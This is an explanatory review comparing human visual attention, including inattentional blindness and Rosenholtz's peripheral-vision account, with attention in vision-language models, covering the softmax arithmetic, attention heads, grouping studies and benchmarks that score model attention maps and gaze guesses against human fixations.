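People can miss a clearly visible object because they are busy with something else, which is called inattentional blindness. In the 1990s, Arien Mack and Irvin Rock studied it by asking people to judge which arm of a cross was longer. After a few trials, an unexpected shape appeared with the cross, and about a quarter of people failed to notice it. Most could see it once they knew to look for it. Rosenholtz (2020), in *Demystifying visual awareness*, points out that people did even worse when the cross was in the periphery and the unexpected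 shape was where they were looking, a result that poor peripheral vision cannot explain.

In the best-known demonstration, by Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris, about half of viewers counting basketball passes in a video failed to notice someone in a gorilla suit walking through the game. The original study did not track where viewers looked. Godwin, Hout and Barnhart write in *Pay Attention to Eye Movement Behavior* that eye tracking has shown that people were looking elsewhere in some cases where they surprisingly failed to notice something, but has ruled this out in others. When Daniel Memmert tracked children's eyes during the gorilla video, those who missed the gorilla had looked at it for about as long as those who noticed it. Trafton Drew and colleagues later put a picture of a gorilla in lung scans that 24 radiologists searched for nodules. Twenty radiologists did not report the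 gorilla, although 12 of them had looked straight at it.

Some of these people may have seen the unexpected object and forgotten it before they were asked, though this is less plausible for a gorilla than for a small grey square. Failing to report an object also does not mean the brain failed to process it. Ira Hyman and colleagues found that walkers avoided a low branch with money hanging from it, but many then said they had seen no money.

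People also notice things they never look at. In experiments that Rosenholtz describes, they could detect some changes 10 degrees from the point of gaze in a photograph. In multiple object tracking, they can keep track of about four identical moving dots at once, so at least three are away from the point of gaze at any moment. The Necker cube, a line drawing that seems to flip between two orientations, provides especially clean evidence. A bright flash can leave an afterimage of the drawing that moves with the eyes, so people can't look at a different part of it. They can still influence which orientation they see by attending to a different corner.

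### How much is limited attention to blame?

Rosenholtz argues that vision scientists have often blamed attention for failures that come from peripheral vision. She banned the word "attention" from her laboratory for a year to find out what was left to explain once she accounted for peripheral vision. She mainly criticises feature integration theory, which Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade published in 1980. According to this theory, the visual system registers simple features such as colour and tilt everywhere at once, but needs attention to combine them into objects. Attention has to move from one object to the next, so people should perceive very little of what they are not attending to. Slow searches and change blindness seemed to confirm this.

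In her model, peripheral vision retains only pooled statistics of a crowded scene. She argues that people lose the same information even when they attend to the periphery. Her laboratory took pairs of photographs from change-blindness experiments and sorted them by how long people needed to find the change. The researchers then told people exactly what would change and where, and tested whether they could see it while looking at a point some distance away. People had to look much closer to the changes that had taken longer to find. They knew where the change was and were presumably attending to it, so inattention is a poor explanation for the difference. Crowding also predicts which searches are slow.

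The peripheral account also explains why two methods of testing which tasks need attention can give conflicting results. One method tests whether people can find a target quickly among many other items. The other tests whether they can judge something in the periphery while doing a demanding task at the point of gaze. For example, people are slow to find a particular scene among other scenes, which suggests that recognising scenes needs attention, but they can easily categorise a single scene while busy with a central task, which suggests that it doesn't. Rosenholtz points out that search displays are usually more cluttered, so crowding makes the same judgement harder.

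If this is right, slow searches and change blindness do not show that the brain barely processes unattended objects. It could process the whole visual field at once, using whatever information the periphery provides. But the limits of peripheral vision can't explain every failure, so there must be some further limit. People often do worse on two tasks at once than on either alone, even when the display and the point of gaze stay the same. Inattentional blindness also depends on what people know they have to do.

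Rosenholtz suggests that this limit is on the complexity of decisions. She assumes that all perception comes from performing some task, often unconsciously, and treats each task as sorting possible images into categories. Two yes-or-no judgements made together require sorting images into four categories instead of two, which takes a more complicated boundary. Someone tracking four dots out of nine has to distinguish the right set from

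$$\binom{9}{4} - 1 = 125$$

wrong ones. The limit can't simply be on difficulty, because experimenters have adjusted viewing times to make the separate tasks equally difficult and still found that some pairs interfere with each other more than others. If a task is too complex, people have to simplify it, for example by favouring one object or one location. On this view, what looks like selective attention is one way of simplifying a decision.

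This might also explain why people see so much of a street at a glance but can remember only about four coloured squares. Rosenholtz tested this idea with VGG-16, a neural network trained to recognise objects. She measured how similar the network's internal vectors were for different arrays of eight squares, which people easily confuse, and looked for street photographs whose vectors were equally similar. Those photographs differed only in details such as the camera angle and the number and position of the cars. The same precision could therefore leave someone unsure about the squares but well informed about the street. She calls the test a "mini experiment" and doubts that it would work in general.

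### Replies from attention researchers

The journal *Behavioral and Brain Sciences* published 30 commentaries on the argument. *Building attention on a firm foundation* (Posner, 2025) replied that attention research rests on solid evidence and can accommodate the findings about search. *Attention is doing just fine! Just don’t take it too seriously* (Kristjánsson and Chetverikov, 2025) argued that a loose concept of attention has helped researchers make progress, and that insisting on one definition can mislead them. *Mechanistic disunity as attention in crisis* (Wu, 2025) agreed with part of the criticism. Wu argued that scientists should explain attention, and that they are mistaken when they use it as the explanation.

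*In defense of attention* (Chapman, Addleman and Störmer, 2025) objects that tasks and decision boundaries cannot account for attention's effects on perception itself. This seems to be the most serious problem for the theory. Rosenholtz acknowledges that attended objects can look slightly higher in contrast or different in size, and that a limit on tasks does not easily explain these effects. The texture experiment is even harder to explain this way, because the cue seems to have changed how finely people saw. The evidence that preparing a saccade reduces crowding is also harder to explain.

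Rosenholtz once favoured a theory in which attention shrinks the regions over which peripheral vision pools information. She gave it up partly because the region sizes that Freeman and Simoncelli found with whole scenes also worked for crowded letters, even though scenes call for broad attention and letters for narrow attention. This suggests that attention changes the pooling only a little, but it doesn't show that the pooling is fixed. Pooling may also not fully explain crowding. In *Beyond Bouma's window* (2019), Doerig, Bornet and colleagues, including Rosenholtz, compared 12 models and found that those with a stage for grouping objects best explained how a display's overall arrangement affects crowding.

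In another test, on inattentional blindness, Steven Most and Robert Astur had people drive through a virtual city, following either blue or yellow arrows. At one junction a motorcycle veered into their path, and fewer people hit it when its colour matched the arrows they were following. The road and the danger were the same for both groups. Under a task-based theory, watching for blue things could count as part of one group's task, but that is hard to distinguish from attention to a colour.

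Rosenholtz's laboratory gave strong reasons to doubt the old evidence from search and change blindness by measuring what people could see in the periphery when they knew where to attend. The proposed limit on complexity is much more speculative. Complexity might be measured by how many neurons a decision uses, how many straight boundaries it needs or how sharply a boundary curves. Until researchers choose a measure and use it to predict which pairs of tasks will interfere, they can explain almost any failure afterward by calling the task too complex.

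### What a gaze record leaves out

Rosenholtz concludes that eye trackers reveal less about attention than researchers used to think, because people take in so much from the periphery. Godwin and colleagues took this as advice to ignore eye movements and objected that eye tracking has settled several disputes about attention. The two sides are closer than this exchange suggests, because Rosenholtz also insists that researchers need to know where people look. She suspects that some supposed effects of covert attention come from unrecorded eye movements. In many experiments on attention to objects, for example, the cue correctly predicts the target's location about 75% to 80% of the time, which gives people a good reason to glance at the cued location. Most of those experiments did not track eye movements, and their effects are often only 10 to 20 milliseconds.

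A fixation is good evidence that a person attended to a place, at least just before the eyes arrived, but weaker evidence that they noticed what was there, as the radiologists' scans show. The absence of a fixation is even weaker evidence that they didn't attend to it. A driver and a vision-language model may be using the same information even if the model's attention map gives a high weight to the lane markings that drivers follow peripherally and the driver's fixation map leaves them blank.

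## What attention computes in a vision-language model

Transformer attention is more like covert attention than gaze, because it gives some parts of an image more weight while keeping every part available. The extent of the resemblance depends on the arithmetic that attention performs, which is fairly simple.

### Queries, keys and values

An attention head multiplies each token's vector by each of three learned matrices to produce a query, a key and a value. The query represents the kind of information the token needs from other tokens, the key represents the kind of information the token contains, and the value is the information used to update other tokens. To update a token, the head compares that token's query with all the keys, then averages the values, weighted by how well each key matches the query.

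The measure of a match is the dot product, which multiplies the corresponding numbers in two vectors and adds up the results. If the rows of $Q$, $K$ and $V$ are the tokens' queries, keys and values, the whole operation is

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)V$$

where $d$ is the length of a query or key. The product $QK^{\top}$ holds a score for every pair of tokens. Softmax then turns a token's scores $s_1, s_2, \ldots$ into positive weights that add up to 1:

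$$w_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

Suppose a token's query has dot products of 16, 8, 0 and 0 with the keys of four patches, and $d$ is 64. Dividing by $\sqrt{64} = 8$ gives scaled scores of 2, 1, 0 and 0. Real values are vectors, but single numbers are enough to show the calculation:

| Patch | Scaled score $s$ | $e^s$ | Weight | Value | Weight × value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.61 | 5 | 3.05 |
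| 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.22 | 3 | 0.67 |
| 3 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.08 |
| 4 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 1 | 0.08 |

The output is the sum of the last column, about 3.9. The model adds this output to the token's existing vector, so attention changes the vector rather than replacing it. Dividing by $\sqrt{d}$ keeps the weights from becoming too lopsided. Without it, the first patch would get 99.97% of the weight.

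An attention map shows only the weights. If the first patch's value were 0.1 instead of 5, its weight would still be 0.61, but it would contribute only 0.06 to the output, less than a tenth of what the second patch contributes. Similarly, *Heads That Write, Not Just Point* (2026) reports that when VLMs have to find the right image among several, the heads that put the most weight on that image are not always the ones that pass on information about it.

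### Patches and words

A VLM uses attention in two places. The first is the encoder, where image patches attend to other patches. In a standard model, the question does not influence this step, so the encoder processes a photograph of a kitchen the same way whether the user asks about the kettle or the floor.

In the language model, each token attends to itself and the tokens before it. The image usually comes before the question, so the question tokens can attend to the visual tokens but not the reverse. To make a text-to-image attention map, researchers take one text token's attention weights on the visual tokens and arrange them by their positions in the image. These weights usually add up to less than 1 because the rest go to text tokens.

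Each layer has many heads, each with its own matrices and therefore its own map. In *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) averaged the maps across heads and layers to look for the object named in a phrase. The average was noisy and was little help in finding it. Most heads put little weight on the image.

They then used 1,000 pairs of photographs and phrases to search for individual heads that did better. They kept heads that put enough weight on the image and favoured those whose patches with above-average weights formed compact clusters. They measured compactness by the entropy of the clusters' shares of these patches, which is 0 for a single cluster and 1.39 for four equal ones. The procedure did not use the correct location of the object, but the heads it favoured tended to be the ones that located the object best.

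Three of these "localization heads" were enough to draw a box around the object. On a standard test, the maps from LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 86.5%, compared with 87.0% for Shikra-7B, a VLM trained to give locations. This shows that the location is available in the attention weights of a few heads, but *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision* (2026) points out that Kang and colleagues did not test whether the model uses those heads to answer.

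Heads in the encoder specialise too. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* (2026) analysed two encoders on 5,000 photographs. It split each patch's vector into a part common to all patches, a part that depends on the patch's position and a remainder that depends on what the image shows there. Some heads mostly matched content with content, others position with position, and others mixed the two. Overall, content accounted for most of the interaction.

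A VLM therefore has no single focus of attention. One head may give most of its weight to a dog while another favors the patches along the left edge and a third favors the word "the". A single map presented as where the model is looking depends on which head the researcher chose or how they averaged the heads.

### Soft and hard attention

The worked example uses soft attention, in which every patch contributes to the output because softmax never gives a weight of exactly zero. Hard attention selects some inputs and leaves the rest unprocessed. A hard version of the example might take the value of the first patch alone, or draw one patch at random using the weights as probabilities.

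Soft attention is easier to train than hard attention. As *A vision transformer architecture for the automated segmentation of retinal lesions* explains, it is differentiable, so the training algorithm can calculate how a small change in any learned number would affect the output. A hard choice stays the same under most small changes and then switches abruptly, which gives the algorithm little information about how to adjust those numbers. Hard attention therefore usually requires a different training method, such as rewarding choices that lead to good results. Networks that process an image as a series of small glimpses use this method.

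Early image-captioning models used both soft and hard attention. In 2015 Kelvin Xu and colleagues published a captioner with a version of each, and they justified the design by comparison with human vision, in which attention makes important features stand out when a scene is cluttered. *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* describes a recent captioner that uses this older kind of soft attention. It divides the image into a 14 by 14 grid. Before each word, it computes a weight for each of the 196 positions and takes the weighted average of their vectors. That average and the previous word then go into an LSTM, a network that carries a summary of the sentence so far from word to word.

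Such a captioner computes one attention map for each word, and all the new information about the image passes through the single average weighted by that map, so it was reasonable to call the map the model's focus. Transformers also use weighted averages, but they don't have this bottleneck, because every head in every layer can take a different average of the same tokens.

### The case for a human counterpart

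The argument that transformer attention is a counterpart of human attention rests on four resemblances. Both select some information over the rest, follow current goals, make the best of limited resources, and move from one thing to another over time. An operation with all four properties would deserve to be called attention even if its mechanism were quite different from the human one.

Transformer attention is selective in a sense. A head's weights add up to 1, so a patch can gain weight only if other tokens lose it. But each head has its own set of weights, so a patch with a low weight in one head may have a high weight in another. A patch with a high weight may also be irrelevant. In *See What You Are Told*, Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that LLaVA-1.5-7B gave high weights to certain patches regardless of the word. For example, the same background patches had high weights for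 both "knife" and "cup".

These patches, called visual attention sinks, had extremely large values in a few fixed positions of their vectors. The marker that opens every text has large values in the same positions, and language models are known to give it a lot of weight for no obvious reason. When Kang and colleagues removed the visual sinks, the model performed about as well as before. A head's weights have to add up to 1 even when nothing relevant is in view, so sinks may simply absorb unneeded weight. A person who attends to a blank patch of wall has less attention left for the knife, but a head that puts its weight on a sink may never have been involved in processing the knife.

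The comparison with human attention is weakest on limited resources, because soft attention doesn't save any computation. A head has to compute a score for every token before it can give any of them a low weight, so a patch with a weight of 0.001 takes as much computation as one with a weight of 0.6. If all 4,096 patches of an image attend to one another, each head computes 4,096², or nearly 17 million, scores in every layer.

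Engineers can save computation by adding a step that discards some visual tokens. *Vision Token Pruning via Query-Vision Interaction Decomposition* (2026) scores each visual token by how much it takes part in the strongest patterns of interaction between the question and the image. Only the highest-scoring tokens go on to the remaining layers. Keeping a quarter of the tokens reduces the number of attention scores among visual tokens in those layers to a sixteenth. This is hard attention, and it resembles human selection more closely than softmax weights do. It is stricter than human selection, though, because later layers have no access to a discarded token, whereas an object that a person ignores usually remains in peripheral vision.

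A vision encoder updates all its patches together in each layer, so its attention doesn't move from patch to patch over time. In the language model, attention weights change with every word, so a head may give more weight to the dog at one word of "a dog chasing a ball" and to the ball at another. These shifts happen in sequence, and earlier words can influence later weights. But the sequence follows the order of the sentence, and a model could describe the ball first without having to locate it first.

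That leaves goals, where the encoder and the language model differ most.

### The grouping argument

Mehrani and Tsotsos (2023) argued in *Self-attention in vision transformers performs perceptual grouping, not attention* that "attention" is the wrong name for the mechanism in vision transformers, the type of network most VLMs use as an encoder. Information in these networks flows only from the image to the output. Human attention also relies on signals in the other direction, which carry goals and expectations. An encoder could therefore imitate, at best, the part of human attention that responds to whatever stands out.

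Mehrani and Tsotsos also argue from the attention formula that similar patches should form groups over several layers. A dot product measures similarity, so a patch gives most weight to patches like itself, and adding the weighted average makes its vector more like theirs. Gestalt psychologists described something like this a century ago, when they observed that people see similar elements as belonging together. Mehrani and Tsotsos equate the operation with relaxation labelling, a method from the 1970s in which a program gives each part of an image a provisional label and then adjusts it to fit the labels of compatible parts.

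The argument from the formula has a gap, because the dot product compares a query with a key, and these come from different matrices. If $x_i$ and $x_j$ are the vectors of two patches, the score before scaling is

$$x_i W_Q W_K^{\top} x_j^{\top}$$

Whether attention groups similar patches depends on the learned matrices $W_Q$ and $W_K$. Suppose a wheel patch has the vector (1, 0), a window patch has the vector (0, 1), and the product $W_Q W_K^{\top}$ swaps the two numbers. The wheel patch then scores 1 with the window patch and 0 with another wheel patch, so it attends more to the window patch than to the patch it resembles.

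Mehrani and Tsotsos tested five families of vision transformers. In one experiment, 1,800 images showed four rows of shapes, with two kinds of shape in alternating rows. The two kinds differed in a single feature, such as hue, size or orientation. For each channel (one number in the vectors that the attention step produces), they measured the average response to each kind of shape, $A_1$ and $A_2$, and calculated a grouping index:

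$$GI = \frac{|A_1 - A_2|}{A_1 + A_2}$$

Responses of 0.6 and 0.4 give an index of 0.2, and equal responses give 0. In the standard model, ViT-base, the average index was above 0.2 for every feature in every layer, and above 0.6 for hue in the first layer. The other models also scored above zero in nearly all layers. In ViT-base, the difference between the shapes and the background shrank sharply in later layers, so the model increasingly mixed the two.

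This is rather weak evidence that attention does the grouping, because a channel that responded only to red would get a high index on a display of red and green shapes even if the patches exchanged no information.

The other experiment tested whether attention picks out the odd item in a scene, as people do when they notice a red shape among green ones almost at once. The researchers used 2,514 artificial displays, each a grid of 49 items with one odd one, and 2,001 photographs of similar objects with one that stood out. They averaged the channels into a single map and checked its peaks from highest to lowest, as with a saliency map, until they reached the odd item. On the artificial displays, most models' attention maps did no better than chance, even with 100 attempts, though they located odd colours more easily than odd sizes or orientations. In the photographs, nearly all the models gave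 the odd object a lower peak than the objects around it. Saliency programs without an attention step did better.

These results are evidence against describing encoder attention as a detector of whatever stands out. But the maps show the output of the attention step averaged over all channels, whereas most published attention maps show weights. Averaging could hide an odd item that stands out in only a few channels. The models also were not trained to find odd items, so the test measures whether the ability arises without that training.

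### Later evidence on grouping

In *Dissecting Query-Key Interaction in Vision Transformers* (2024), Pan, Philip and colleagues examined the product of the query and key matrices. They found that in many vision transformers, early layers attend more to similar tokens, as Mehrani and Tsotsos would expect, but late layers attend increasingly to dissimilar ones. They interpret this attention to dissimilar tokens as providing context, for example by relating an object to its background. The 2026 analysis of content and position also found that queries and keys favour similar features in early layers and mostly unrelated ones in late layers. Grouping by similarity therefore describes the early layers better than the whole encoder.

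The groups may not correspond to objects, because different objects, such as a red car and a red boat, can have similar patches. In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?*, Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) trained a simple classifier to tell from two patches' vectors whether the patches belonged to the same object. With the encoder DINOv2-Large, the classifier was right 90.2% of the time, compared with 72.6% for always answering "different". In a test image with two identical red cars, the middle layers kept the two cars separate, while later layers increasingly treated all the red cars as one group.

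The information about objects was thus in the vectors, but it explained little about the attention weights. The correlation between the weights and the classifier's scores was 0.16 in one middle layer and 0.20 in another, so the two shared at most 4% of their variance. Li and colleagues expected a modest figure because attention does many other things. Even so, it is too low to support the view that attention consists mainly of grouping patches into objects. (Knowing which patches belong together is also only part of the problem. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, point out that a system also has to know which features go together, for example that the circle is the blue thing.)

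*Human-like Object Grouping in Self-supervised Vision Transformers* (Adeli, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) compared this kind of grouping with human perception. 72 students looked at a dot in the middle of a photograph while a second dot flickered about 3 or 6 degrees away. They had to say as quickly as possible whether both dots were on the same object. An eye tracker ended the trial if their gaze moved more than a degree, so they had to judge the second dot without looking directly at it. They were right 90% of the time and answered faster when the dots were on the same object, especially when the dots were close together.

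The researchers then trained a small network to make the same judgement from a model's vectors for the two patches. Guessing would give 50%:

| Model | Type | Training | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 ViT | Transformer | Without labels | 91.9% |
| ViT, larger dataset | Transformer | To name objects | 72.2% |
| DINOv3 ConvNeXt | Convolutional | To imitate a DINOv3 transformer | 86.7% |
| ConvNeXt, larger dataset | Convolutional | To name objects | 67.4% |

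The DINOv3 transformer's vectors also best predicted how long people took on each trial. Across nine models, those whose patch similarities followed object outlines more closely were better at predicting human response times (rank correlation 0.95). An earlier study from the same group, *Affinity-based Attention in Self-supervised Transformers Predicts Dynamics of Object Grouping in Humans* (2023), modelled human object grouping as attention that spreads through an object from one patch to similar ones.

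These results are the best evidence so far that grouping in vision transformers resembles human grouping, but Adeli and colleagues measured the similarity of the patches' vectors, not attention weights. ConvNeXt, which has no self-attention, grouped nearly as well after learning from a DINOv3 transformer, so how a model is trained evidently matters more than whether it has attention. Self-attention may still make such grouping easier to learn, since transformers improved more than convolutional networks when the researchers trained both to copy DINOv3's pattern of similarities.

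### Attention directed by a question

The grouping argument concerns encoders, but researchers also cite it as a reason for caution about VLMs. *Human-Like Attention?* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2026) does so when it warns against equating self-attention with human attention. In a VLM, however, the language model receives the user's question, and attention from text to image can depend on what the user wants to know.

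*Using OCR Heads to Verbalize Image Semantics* (2026) identified heads in Qwen3-VL models that help read text in images. Given a picture of a mouse with a subtitle, two of these heads attended to the subtitle when the model was asked to transcribe the text, and to the mouse when it was asked which animal was in the image. The picture was the same both times, so the prompt must have caused the difference, much as Yarbus's questions caused the differences in his recordings.

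Not every model responds this way. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) compared prompts that called for an answer from the image with prompts that called for prior knowledge. In Qwen-VL and LLaVA-NeXT, the selected attention heads put 19 to 24 percentage points more of their weight on the image when the answer had to come from it. In PaliGemma, comparable heads kept between 50% and 90% of their weight on the image with both kinds of prompt. A goal can therefore change a model's answer without greatly changing how its heads divide their weight between image and text.

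The captioning experiment in *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models* shows that training a model for a new task changes its attention, but it doesn't show how one network responds to a new instruction. People and models either described a photograph or said what someone in it was paying attention to. The task seems to have an even stronger effect here for captioners with a transformer decoder (the part that writes the text). The correlation between their maps for the two tasks was about 0.35, compared with 0.66 for human gaze and about 0.75 for captioners with an LSTM decoder. But each captioner had further training for the second task, so its two maps came from networks with different learned weights. Averaging also affects the comparison with people, because the human maps combine many people's gaze, which removes individual differences and makes the two tasks look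 more alike.

At least some of the heads that attend to the image also affect the answer. When *Process then Retrieve* (2026) switched off the 20 vision heads that contributed most, the share of captions that another VLM judged accurate fell from 83% to 66%, and the model relied more on what captions usually contain. *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?* (2026) notes that high attention weight on the image is not enough to identify such heads, because attention sinks also receive high weight.

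Attention from text to image is therefore the strongest candidate for goal-directed attention, but it acts at a later stage than human attention can. In Yeshurun and Carrasco's texture experiment, a cue seems to have changed how finely people saw the cued location. A question that follows the image in a VLM can change what the model takes from the visual tokens, but it cannot make the encoder record the stripes on a shoe in finer detail.

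## Whether attention maps match human gaze and explain answers

A heat map of "where the model looks" can show three different things. It may show attention weights read from the network while it processes a picture. It may show the coordinates the model gives when researchers ask it where a person would look. Or it may show how much the model's answer changes when researchers erase each object from the picture in turn. These measures can disagree. For example, a model might give its highest attention weight to a patch of carpet, predict that people would look at the dog, and produce an answer that depends on the lead in the owner's hand.

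Researchers mostly judge attention weights and gaze predictions by how well they match human fixations. Removing part of an image and measuring how the model's answer changes tests what the answer depends on, which a doctor looking at a map over an X-ray would want to know.

### Scoring a map against fixations

To compare a model's attention map with human gaze, researchers usually blur the recorded fixations into a heat map. A Pearson correlation then measures how closely the values in the two maps follow each other. A rank correlation does the same after replacing each value with its rank. Normalised scanpath saliency (NSS) rescales the model's map to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then averages its values at the places people fixated. For example, a map of four cells with values 1, 2, 3 and 6 has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 1.87. If every fixation fell on the cell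 with value 6, the NSS would be (6 − 3)/1.87 = 1.6.

The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that a map gives a fixated place a higher value than a comparison place. In the four-cell example it is 1, the maximum. People tend to look near the centre of photographs, so a map can score well just by favouring the centre. Shuffled AUC corrects for this by taking the comparison places from fixations on other pictures.

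None of these measures reflects how concentrated a map is. The values 0.2498, 0.2499, 0.2500 and 0.2503 describe almost uniform attention, but they get the same scores as 1, 2, 3 and 6. Overlap measures do distinguish the two sets, because they convert each map's values to shares of its total, then add up the smaller of the two maps' shares in each cell.

People don't all look at the same places, so a model's raw score for matching human gaze is hard to interpret unless we know how well one person's gaze predicts another's. Researchers call that agreement the human upper bound and often report a model's score as a percentage of it.

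### Attention weights and gaze

In *Attention Alignment Between Humans and Vision-Language Models*, Isaac Christian and colleagues made an unusually well-controlled comparison of model attention and human gaze. They trained four small captioners on the same captions with the same settings, one for each pairing of an encoder (a convolutional network (CNN) or a vision transformer (ViT)) with a decoder (an LSTM or a transformer). They then compared the models' attention maps on 200 photographs with the fixations of 49 people, of whom 22 described the photographs and 27 said what someone in each photograph was paying attention to (the "social" task).

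The captioners with LSTM decoders reached 81 to 89% of the human upper bound, and those with transformer decoders reached 47 to 74%. The type of decoder explained 43% of the variance in participants' average scores, and the type of encoder explained 9%. The table gives these scores along with those of two much larger VLMs and some simple baselines. The last two columns show how much of the match remains after accounting for where people looked on average in the other photographs:

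| Map | Social | Describe | Social, centre bias removed | Describe, centre bias removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN with LSTM | 89% | 89% | 68% | 54% |
| ViT with LSTM | 81% | 83% | 66% | 63% |
| CNN with transformer | 74% | 60% | 54% | 48% |
| ViT with transformer | 57% | 47% | 52% | 36% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 86% | 94% | 78% | 89% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 76% | 66% | 54% | 32% |
| GBVS saliency map | 76% | 92% | 20% | 21% |
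| Outlines of people | 98% | 80% | 92% | 72% |
| Average fixation map | 74% | 94% | −2% | −3% |

The percentages make the match look closer than it is because the upper bound is low. Two people's maps of the same photograph had an average rank correlation of only 0.27 in the social task and 0.25 in the description task. A model could also exceed this bound. If each person's map consists of a shared pattern plus independent noise of about the same size for everyone, a model that reproduced the shared pattern perfectly would correlate with each person's map at roughly √0.27 = 0.52, almost twice the "upper bound", compared with 0.24 for the best captioner.

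The baselines are also hard to beat. In the description task, the average fixation map matched people better than any of the four captioners did, even though it is practically the same for every photograph. GBVS scored 92% in that task mainly because its maps resemble the average map, and it fell to 21% once the researchers removed that component. The captioners kept between 36% and 68%, so their weights contain information about where people look in a particular picture. A plain outline of the people in the photograph still did better than all four captioners.

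To measure how widely each map spread its weight, Christian and colleagues calculated its entropy, scaled so that $H$ is 1 for uniform attention and 0 for a single peak:

$$H = -\frac{\sum_i w_i \log w_i}{\log 196}$$

$196^H$ is then the number of patches that would give the same entropy if they shared the weight equally. For human fixations, it was about 18 of the 196 patches in the social task and 26 in the description task. It was between 91 and 148 for the transformer captioners and about 195 for the LSTM captioners, whose attention was therefore almost uniform. Rank correlation doesn't measure this difference, but that isn't the only reason the LSTM captioners did well, because they also did best on five other measures, including overlap. The team suggests that spreading the weight widely may help a map cover the places people fixate while exploring a new picture, which a captioner doesn't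 need to do.

Transformer captioners also changed their attention maps more between tasks than LSTM captioners did, which the researchers count in the transformers' favour because they see it as human-like. The between-task correlations given earlier make that somewhat doubtful, since the human correlation was closer to the LSTM captioners' correlation than to the transformers'.

The scores also depend on how the researchers chose the attention maps. An LSTM captioner has one map per word, but each transformer captioner has 32 heads, and the researchers used the head that best matched human gaze. They tested it on photographs they had not used to choose it, so its score is a fair estimate for that head but little guide to the other 31. Molmo has 784 heads, so a search through them is more likely to find one that resembles gaze. The LSTM decoders scored higher without any such search, which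 makes their advantage more convincing. However, the two kinds of decoder also differed in size and depth, so the attention mechanism may not be the only cause.

The team also used the maps to predict brain activity in eight people who had viewed about 1,000 photographs in a scanner. The team expected the best predictions in parietal cortex, which helps assign priority to places in the visual field, but the predictions there were the worst. The encoder also mattered more than the decoder, whereas the decoder mattered more for predicting gaze. The participants had kept their eyes on the centre of each picture, so their brain activity may be a poor guide to what happens when people look around.

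Earlier studies mostly found that attention in networks that caption images or answer questions about them matched human attention poorly. In 2019, Sen He and colleagues reported that a captioning network's attention matched human attention less closely than a saliency model did. According to Christian and colleagues, Viktor Kewenig and colleagues found in 2023 that training on images and text together improved the match, but that the attention still fell well short of matching human patterns.

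In vision transformers without a language model, how closely attention matches human gaze seems to depend greatly on the kind of training. *Emergence of human-like attention and distinct head clusters in self-supervised vision transformers* (Yamamoto, Akahoshi and Kitazawa, 2025) found that attention resembled human gaze in networks trained without labels by a method called DINO, but tended to be scattered in networks trained with labels. According to the University of Osaka's *Self-trained vision transformers mimic human gaze with surprising precision*, the heads in the layers with human-like attention fell into three groups. One concentrated on the centres of figures, such as faces, another on whole figures, and the third on the background. A person can't fixate a face and the background at the same moment, but the network computes all three kinds of map for every picture, so researchers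 must choose which one to call its gaze.

### The model's guesses about gaze

A model can answer a question about where people look even if nothing inside it resembles looking. Han Zhang tested both possibilities in the same two VLMs for *Emergent Goal-Directed Attention in Large Vision-Language Models*. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it each received 4,887 photographs with instructions either to search for an object or to study the scene for a memory test. They replied with coordinates, which Zhang blurred into maps and compared with the fixations of people who had done the same tasks. These are the average correlations, along with published results for two networks trained on human fixations:

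| Task | Qwen | Gemma | DeepGaze II | Network trained on fixations from this dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search, object present | 0.73 | 0.70 | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| Search, object absent | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.54 |
| Memory test | 0.48 | 0.42 to 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.59 |

The high scores when the object was present are the least informative, because the prompt told the models to point to the object if they could see it, and people end up looking at it too. When the picture had no bottle, the models had to use knowledge of where bottles usually are. Their guesses still matched the gaze of people searching the picture better than the gaze of people memorising it (0.45 against 0.19 for Qwen). DeepGaze II learned from the gaze of people with no search task, which explains why it predicted searches poorly.

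Zhang also built maps from the same models' attention weights. These matched human gaze less well than the models' guesses did, though they also matched better when the model and the people had the same task. To get even this match, Zhang used 54 other pictures to find the layers that best matched human gaze, subtracted the weights that the rest of the prompt gave to each place, and favoured heads with concentrated maps. The guesses are evidently not a simple readout of the attention weights. They don't seem to come from a simulated search either, because Qwen often concluded that an absent object wasn't there before listing places where it might have been, and neither model predicted the order of people's fixations during search.

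HVSBench, from *Do Multimodal Large Language Models See Like Humans?* (Lin, Ye and Lau, 2024), tests models' knowledge of human viewing more broadly. Its 85,147 questions, built from existing records of gaze and visual prominence, ask, for example, which object stands out most, how many objects stand out, or where a person would look next. Ten people answered 74% correctly, compared with 41% for the best of 13 models and 28% for random guessing. Newer models have narrowed the gap only a little. *Do MLLMs Exhibit Human-like Perceptual Behaviors?* (Lin, Ye and colleagues) reports a best score of 48.5%, from Qwen3-VL-235B.

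The average combines very different scores on different questions. Qwen3-VL-235B could tell which of two scanpaths was recorded on the picture shown, rather than on a different picture, 76% of the time for free viewing and 87% for search. But no model ranked all the prominent objects in the correct order more than 15% of the time.

Models also had trouble producing their own scanpaths. The benchmark scores the positions in a scanpath from 0 to 1. People score 0.886 against one another, and even a human scanpath from the wrong picture gets 0.830. The best model scored 0.848 for free viewing, only about a third of the way from the wrong-picture score to the human one.

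In the 2024 tests, GPT-4o chose a van as the most prominent object in a street scene where people had looked more at a person. It justified the choice by the van's size and central position, which hints at why it makes such errors. Telling GPT-4o what usually draws the eye raised its score for identifying the most prominent object from 31% to 42%, but lowered its accuracy on questions about free viewing and search.

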